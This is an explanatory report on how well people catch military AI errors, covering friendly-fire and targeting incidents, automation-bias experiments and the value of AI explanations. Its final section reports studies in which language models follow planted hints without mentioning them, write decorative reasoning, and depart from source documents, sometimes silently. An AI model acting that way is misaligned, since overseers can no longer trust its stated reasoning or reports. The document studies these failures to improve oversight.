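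Much about the case is still unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unreported. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. Most frustratingly, nobody has publicly explained what made officials look again, how senior they were, or how much time was left, so it is impossible to tell whether a procedure caught the error or somebody happened to ask a good question. Luck becomes more plausible given CNN's report that different parts of the military and intelligence services use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

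The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source, and a similar mistake in 1993 ended without fighting. American intelligence believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. China was furious, and the United States refused to apologise. But China had agreed to that inspection. An armed boarding during a war, which Chinese sailors might have resisted, would have been much riskier.

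### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

Air defence crews face the opposite problem from Petrov's, because they do come under real attack and can die if they hesitate. The frigate USS Stark had not fired in its own defence when two Iraqi missiles hit it in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the altitude correctly. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from its data that the aircraft was climbing through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian code. The captain had less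 than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Fogarty's report attributed the misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. The large displays also did not show altitude, so an operator had to call up a number on a small screen and compare it with earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat. He later said he had assumed the better-equipped cruiser's crew knew something he did not.

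The Vincennes case shows that the human is not always more reliable than the machine. The captain had full authority to hold fire, and his crew could have called up the correct data with a few keystrokes. More authority over the machine would have changed nothing, but assigning a second person to read the altitude aloud from the screen might have helped. The case also shows that a rival can mistake an error for a deliberate attack, as many Iranian leaders did. Some historians think that fear of a wider American war helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq that summer.

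In 2003, the Patriot air defence system itself misidentified aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. Britain's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had also trained to recognise threats, but had little practice at spotting false ones.

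On 2 April, Patriot units in Iraq reported an incoming ballistic missile that was in fact a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. In *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. Unlike the crew that fired at the Tornado, this crew was on the loop rather than in it, and did not realise that a launch was about to happen.

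The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and criticised its largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare failure was likely to hit somebody.

A more recent case shows that noticing an error does not stop it unless someone who can act learns of it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea after misidentifying them as hostile missiles, hitting one and missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the two shots came within about a minute of each other and that the ship also targeted a third jet without firing. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes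 of chaos*, the first sign of trouble outside the cruiser came when the carrier group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a contact supposed to be an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Over the next few minutes, word spread that this might be friendly fire, but nobody gave an order.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under the age of 12. Other counts are as low as about 150. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found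 from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and as of September the US military had not officially accepted responsibility. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), from the Associated Press, states as fact that the missile was American.

The explanation for the strike comes mostly from unnamed officials. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. In July, CNN reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about outdated entries in the database, according to Vaso Sgourdou (2026) of HuffPost Greece. The Decoder's *The US military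 used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the building as a school. If these reports are right, the US military already had information that could have prevented the strike.

In September, officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes of the strike included outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was only one of several causes. The evidence about staffing is firmer. A letter from the US lawmakers Crow and Warren to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cites a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that people working to prevent civilian harm had left their positions across the department.

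The role of the Maven command system remains in dispute. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Nobody has shown publicly whether the school's coordinates were among them, whether Maven ranked the target, or whether it only displayed an entry that people had listed years before. Those who investigated the strike asked whether a person had verified the target, and nearly a month later they had no official answer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

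An outdated record would have misled a planner with a paper map too. The more plausible criticism of Maven is that it let the military attack more targets than its staff could check. That is probably part of the explanation, but the number of targets did not rule out careful review. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could complete in one 12-hour shift. Speed may have removed the last chance to catch the error, but the wall had been standing for about ten years, so people had many chances to correct the record long before the war.

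After the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Although this answers overreliance on AI with more AI, software is well suited to checking the dates of many target records against those of the newest satellite images. But if the new check draws on the same database as the old one, it will approve the same mistake, and reviewers will feel safer about accepting it.

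### Why some checks worked

The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the machine reported | Evidence of an error | Time to decide | Who could say no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Massive Soviet attack | Sensors had detected no launches | About 6 minutes | Duty officers, then leaders | Alarm dismissed |
| NORAD, 1980 | Two missiles, then many more | No launches detected; numbers did not match | Minutes | Duty officers, then leaders | Alarm dismissed |
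| Petrov, 1983 | Five US missiles | Too few missiles; nothing on radar | About 5 minutes | Petrov could call it false; superiors decided | Alarm dismissed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft (correct) | The ship's own data | Under 4 minutes | Captain | 290 dead |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radar missile | Wider air picture, which the crew lacked | About 1 minute | Battery crew | 2 dead |
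| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Location of friendly aircraft | Very little | Crew, if they intervened | 1 dead |
| Minab, 2026 | Military target (Maven's role disputed) | Newer images; reportedly a note and warnings | Years to fix the record; unknown on the day | Central Command | About 150 or more dead |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Nuclear components | The intelligence behind the report | Unknown | Officials, rank unknown | Boarding called off |

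The successes and failures differ less in the time available than one might expect. Petrov had only a minute or so more than the captain of the Vincennes, and the military had years to notice the school. Extra time helped when people used it to consult a different source, as the officers at NORAD did. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had nobody to ask, and waiting longer might not have saved the Tornado unless the crew had also had a link to the wider air picture.

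The outcome also depended on what would happen if nobody intervened. After a nuclear alarm, several more people had to act before anything irreversible happened, and the boarding party still had to board. The Patriot in automatic mode could fire without a further decision. Reviewing a long list of targets may be closer to the Patriot case than to the nuclear alarm, even when somebody formally approves each target, because the strike goes ahead unless a reviewer objects. None of these checks can recall a weapon already in flight, such as the BrahMos missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022.

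People also check unusual decisions more carefully than routine ones. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been extraordinary, and several people probably had reason to ask where the intelligence came from. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that day. This is encouraging for nuclear decisions, which will always be extraordinary, but less so for the ordinary strikes and intercepts that might start a wider war. Reviewers of those may be busy and inclined to agree with the machine, as experiments on automation bias would suggest.

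### The cases that nobody remembers

These eight incidents are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often human checks work. Petrov became a hero because the stakes were enormous and he turned out to be right. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation becomes known only if the result is terrible and somebody traces it back to the approval. The ship incident became public months later because four people talked to reporters.

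After the NORAD alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the warning system had produced about 3,700 lesser alarms in 18 months, and about 150 serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. The officers correctly dismissed every one. But because no attack ever came, an officer who automatically dismissed every alarm would have done equally well. Nuclear warning records therefore show that people reject false alarms, but not that they can tell a false alarm from a true one.

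There is no public count of how many other targets on the first day of the Iran war rested on records as old as Minab's, how many of those a reviewer removed, or how many valid targets reviewers removed by mistake. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both the Minab strike and the ship incident, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). That inquiry could explain what went wrong in each case, but a random sample of 100 other targets from the war's first day would reveal more about how often human review catches an outdated record.

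## How often do supervisors notice that an AI is wrong?

In the most relevant military experiment so far, officer cadets switched to a wrong answer from an AI about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for comparable civilians. Researchers can measure this in experiments because they know which answers are wrong. No armed force has published equivalent figures for real targets. Other experiments show that people also ignore good advice, so the share of AI errors a supervisor catches means little without knowing how many sound recommendations the supervisor blocked.

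### Acting on errors and missing them

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the usual division of automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that software has mislabelled as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a radar operator who has stopped watching the raw picture may overlook an approaching aircraft because no alarm has sounded.

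A rule that a person must approve each recommendation protects only against errors of commission. If the system fails to detect an attack, the person has no recommendation to review. Almost all the recent experiments also test only errors of commission, so much less is known about how often officers miss what a modern AI system leaves out.

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is known to be more reliable.

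### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to compare a few features, such as the shape of the tail, and had five practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

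After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers told them that it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The recommendation could be right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

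The AI was often right, so changing an answer to follow its advice was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background corrected an error in only about half of the changes they made on AI advice, and the rest were new mistakes. For those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of the changes were corrections.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants, members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9 per cent. Counting only the rounds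 in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to attend West Point. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were better at the task too, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

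Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of cases, but this figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the AI's advice. The same problem would make the 8 per cent figure slightly too low.

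People may also have done better in both experiments than they would at work. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. An officer reviewing a list of targets normally sees the machine's answer first.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

A test with a more realistic targeting system found aversion to AI rather than automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy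 collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares trust in two sources and doesn't measure the ability to spot a mistake. Someone could approve fewer of the AI's targets and still approve most of its wrong ones. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and they had no queue of other targets waiting.

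In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger near friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had a label, right or wrong, like those that AI software puts on objects. The labels did not significantly affect the cadets' decisions, even in a second round with blurred films.

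The cadets avoided being misled by wrong labels, but they also failed to benefit from correct ones. In one set of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the stranger held a rifle and 32 per cent when the stranger held an unusually shaped camera. If cadets had believed the correct labels, they would have avoided many of the mistaken shots at strangers holding cameras. They had good reason to distrust the labels, which were wrong half the time. Many said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake.

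Civilian studies suggest that people catch an AI's errors when they could have done the task themselves. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes. The questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) were harder. Of the questions the AI got wrong, people answered 19 per cent correctly on their own and 25 per cent with its help, a difference that could be chance. Its help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it got right. An officer who could not have assessed a target without the software will probably not notice when its assessment is wrong.

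### Ability and willingness

Suppose again that 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and consider two supervisors.

| | Cautious supervisor | Trusting supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60% (30) | 20% (10) |
| Wrong recommendations let through | 20 | 40 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 10% (95) | 2% (19) |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 24% | 34% |

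The cautious supervisor lets through half as many errors as the trusting one, but three-quarters of the cautious supervisor's rejections are mistaken. A commander who looked only at the rejections would think the trusting supervisor had better judgement.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the willingness to reject. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion and that the supervisor rejects those above a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound recommendations and another, higher on average, for wrong ones. Ability is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

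ability = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of sound ones rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The cautious supervisor scores 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and the trusting one scores −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21. The cautious supervisor is somewhat better at telling right from wrong, but most of the difference in errors caught comes from a greater willingness to reject recommendations. If the trusting supervisor kept the same ability but lowered the threshold enough to reject 10 per cent of sound recommendations, they would catch about 47 per cent of the errors and let 26 through instead of 40. The cautious supervisor lets 20 through, so better ability accounts for only six of the 20 additional errors caught.

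A commander can order supervisors to be more or less willing to override the AI, but their ability to spot its errors depends on information, time and skill. In stopping 20 more errors, the cautious supervisor also blocks 76 more sound recommendations, or nearly four for each error stopped. That is worthwhile if the errors are strikes that could bring another country into the war, but it may be far too dangerous if the recommendations are to shoot down missiles heading for one's own ship.

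### Time, volume, rank and confidence

Time pressure mainly reduces supervisors' ability to notice errors, because they have less chance to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time and could see less of the aircraft. They were slightly more likely to change their answers, and either difference could be the reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with exceptions for urgent defence. That might prevent purely reflexive approval, but it is less time than Horowitz and Kahn's participants had in the hardest rounds to compare three features of an aircraft.

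As the number of targets grows, more errors get through even if the supervisor catches the same share of them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If 5 per cent are wrong and a cautious supervisor misses 40 per cent of those, two wrong targets a year get through with the human process and 365 with the AI system. In practice, the supervisor would probably also miss a larger share, because each target would receive less attention.

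There is little evidence on the effect of rank, since none of these experiments had a junior officer contradict a superior. Rank could make operators less willing to reject recommendations, because someone who has just blocked 95 sound ones will have to explain those rejections to a commander who wanted the strikes. Commanders also directly set the standard for approving targets. Early reports from Gaza suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from the AI system Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator who followed the rules could approve a wrong target without any automation bias.

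Fear of blame may affect operators in the loop and on the loop differently. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Fear of blame should therefore make an operator in the loop slower to approve a strike, and an operator on the loop slower to stop one.

Confident presentation makes people more willing to accept advice but doesn't help them judge whether it is right. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as thoroughly tested. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was deliberately made wrong as often as the other, though in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people a model's judgement together with its stated confidence made them less accurate when the model was wrong. Showing the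 judgement alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

A good record can make supervisors just as likely to miss an AI's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Approving each decision or watching the whole system

If individual reviewers are this unreliable, a military could rely on them less. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that people should exercise control mainly when they design a system. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van, so they judge each van by its movements, its timing and what is nearby. Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can build them into a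 model. He adds that a tired soldier in a hurry will hardly do better than the model when a situation is too unusual for it.

He adds that someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in exchange for fewer civilian deaths, and that this should be settled in advance as policy. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in its pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

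The worked example supports him up to a point. If designers halved the system's errors from 50 to 25, the trusting supervisor would let 20 through and block about 20 sound recommendations. The cautious supervisor let through the same number of errors before the improvement, but blocked 95 sound recommendations. Greater accuracy might make the trusting supervisor complacent, but if their catch rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, only two or three more errors would get through.

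Human intervention also makes some systems perform worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a catapult launch follows well-understood physics, while judging whether a rival will treat a strike as a serious escalation means predicting how people will react. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models.

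The main weakness of system-wide monitoring is that it cannot catch a single catastrophic error. If a system's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, checking a few hundred results would probably reveal it. But a single recommendation to strike an embassy would not show up in the results until after the strike. Case-by-case approval would at least give the cautious supervisor a 60 per cent chance of stopping it, if it were as easy to spot as the average error.

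Santoro's argument also concerns an operator who has no more information than the system. That fairly describes many targeting cells, but the officers who dismissed false nuclear alarms had other evidence to consult. Human approval is much more useful when the person approving can check such evidence.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that people should make every lethal decision in close ground combat because machines cannot judge intent. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He believes that software that flags contradictions might have helped, so his story supports the case for independent information at least as strongly as the case for human judgement.

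Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to confuse them. But the ships and aircraft of rival powers also meet there, so an error, though it may be less likely, could hit another state's forces and lead to escalation.

A military can combine forms of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat correcting single outputs and monitoring overall performance as separate layers, with different people responsible for each. Because staff are limited, careful review of individual outputs is probably best reserved for actions that could draw in another state. Those actions are hard to recognise in advance, as with the school in Minab, which was on a list of ordinary targets.

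### Training, second reviewers and planted errors

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but nobody has shown which part of the cadets' education helped, if any. A short introduction to AI might even do harm. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI accepted more AI advice than people with almost none, although their study compared different people and did not train anyone. CSET recommends examining operators involved in lethal operations and regularly certifying their units. Both measures would be more useful if they tested how many AI errors operators catch and how many sound recommendations operators reject.

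A second supervisor can help a great deal if their mistakes are independent of the first's, but adds nothing if both miss the same errors. When two cautious supervisors make independent mistakes and either can reject a recommendation, the errors let through fall from 20 to eight, while the sound recommendations blocked rise from 95 to about 180.

Agreement between reviewers who share a weakness can mislead people more than a single opinion. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. When several AIs agreed on the wrong answer, the rate rose to more than 10 per cent. A second AI is therefore a poor substitute for a second source, and a human second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's opinion.

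Armed forces lack data on how often reviewers catch AI errors, but they could collect it by planting errors. Airport security already tests its screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A military could likewise add recommendations it knows to be false to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. Reviewers may do worse on these than their overall record suggests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people generally judged AI-written work less accurately when it contained planted errors than when it had none. Measuring a 60 per cent catch rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 planted errors, so for most reviewers the test would have to run for weeks.

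Too many planted errors could teach reviewers to distrust a system that is usually right. This happened to the Australian cadets, though their labels were wrong far more often than a real test would require. The greater danger is that somebody acts on a planted error, as NORAD began to do in 1979 when test data reached its live computers. Even the cautious supervisor would approve 40 out of 100 false targets, so a separate safeguard would have to remove them all before they reached a weapon.

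## Do explanations help people decide when to overrule an AI?

Explanations usually make people agree with an AI more often without making them much better at spotting its mistakes. They help more when people can check them against another source, such as the original photograph or a document. The best kind of explanation also depends partly on how much time an officer has to decide.

### What an officer can see

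*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through an example on a submarine. Software scans the view from the periscope, finds three vessels and labels two of them civilian. It cannot classify the third, which is heading towards the submarine. Mistaking a civilian boat for a warship could lead the crew to attack it, while the opposite mistake could get the crew killed.

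The officer first sees a confidence score for each class the image classifier was trained to recognise. The scores usually add up to 100 per cent. Here "training ship", which the white paper treats as a civilian class, gets 28 per cent and "patrol boat", a military class, gets 20 per cent. Because the scores are low and close together, the software displays a warning that it needs the officer's help.

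A confidence score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. The score also covers only the classes the software has learned. If the scores in the example add up to 100, the two leading labels, both wrong, together received less than half of the total.

The officer then opens a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to a label. One method, Grad-CAM, works backwards through the neural network to find the regions that raised the score. Another, RISE, needs no access to the network's interior. It makes many copies of the image with random patches hidden, runs each copy through the classifier and records the score:

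heat of a pixel = average score for the label across the copies in which that pixel is visible

For the military label, the heatmap highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon for hunting whales and concludes that this is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

The heatmap showed the officer where to look, but recognising the harpoon took the officer's own knowledge, and zooming in might have been enough without the heatmap. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB picked the image to illustrate the method and report no test with real officers. The software displayed a warning only because its scores were close. If it had rated the boat 90 per cent military, the officer would have seen no warning and might never have opened the heatmap. The white paper suggests that the training data contained no whaling boats and treats the low scores as a sign of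 this, but neural networks can also give very high scores to kinds of objects missing from their training data.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. In this case, the software could erase the harpoon from the image and run the classifier again. If the military score fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the officer would know that the harpoon had produced most of the original score. This is more direct than a heatmap, but someone has to choose which change to try, and an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data.

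A language model can also explain itself in words, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (its "chain of thought") or by justifying the answer afterwards. It might write that the vessel carries a harpoon and is therefore probably a whaler. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of such explanations. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, a plausible one makes sense to the reader, and a useful one helps the reader achieve a goal. A fluent paragraph is nearly always plausible, so readers can easily assume it is also faithful.

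For the fishing boat, provenance would give the time of the image, the sensor that took it and the software that processed it. Provenance does not explain the model's judgement and would not have helped with the harpoon, but it could reveal that the officer was looking at an old picture.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two studies from 2021 shaped most later experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide for themselves before they saw the advice. This reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that helped most.

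Recent results are similar. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of this, half saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical specifications.

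| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mostly because people accepted more advice and the advice was usually right. On the measure of ability from the previous section, where zero means that someone cannot tell right advice from wrong, participants scored about 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were generally poor at overruling the AI, which had been right about two-thirds of the times they did so.

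Showing separate verdicts could mislead operators of military displays that put radar, infrared and intercepts side by side. Mishra and colleagues made the AI equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. People still followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Agreement between independent sensors is good evidence, but an operator may not know whether two readings are independent or come from the same model.

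*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the US Army Research Laboratory, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style improved accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase with explanations came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

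The extremely persuasive explanations also made people much slower to answer, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. In an earlier experiment by the same team, information about the AI's uncertainty did improve decisions. A well-calibrated numerical estimate of that uncertainty may therefore help an operator in a hurry more than a written explanation.

Explanations have improved decisions in some tasks but not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations did not help people with abstract visual puzzles. But on logic problems from the American law school admission test, they produced the highest accuracy and helped people recover from the AI's errors better than expert-written explanations did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier studies and found that explanations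 helped people detect deceptive writing but added little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative.

A likely reason is that a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is little help to someone who can't see the pattern. If so, written explanations should be more useful to a staff officer reviewing the case for a strike than to a radar operator trying to identify a blip.

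### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the model's answer and its reasoning change together. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the main methods. One is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular wrong answer is correct. Models have changed their answers to match such hints without mentioning the hints in their reasoning. In a headquarters, the hint might be a note that the commander already believes a vessel is hostile. The model could then agree with the commander but cite only the vessel's speed and course as its reasons.

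In other methods, researchers alter the reasoning itself by inserting a mistake, cutting it short or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models and found that most of them produced "decorative" steps, which made little difference to the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason did much better. With OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent of the time on medical questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites earlier work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models. These results are encouraging, but a model that relies on its written steps in one subject may not do so in another, so a military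 would have to run the test on its own tasks. Even a model that needs every step it writes may leave out something else that influenced its answer.

Models can also depart from a source document that a task requires them to stick to, which could affect intelligence work directly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied what models do in these cases. On the kind of source most likely to cause such departures, Claude Sonnet argued in 65 per cent of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then gave an answer that did not follow the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81 per cent of the time.

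Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of an enemy broadcast full of false claims. The analyst needs to see those claims because they may show what the enemy is planning, so a model that quietly corrects them would remove evidence. Claude's written reasoning would at least reveal the change to a reader who knew the original instruction, but GPT-4o's would not.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that a military could use before buying a system. The tester changes the factor that the model's explanation gave as decisive and runs the model again. For example, if a model rates a ship hostile and the stated reason is that the ship switched off its tracking signal, the tester switches the signal back on in the scenario. If the model still rates the ship hostile and equally threatening, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

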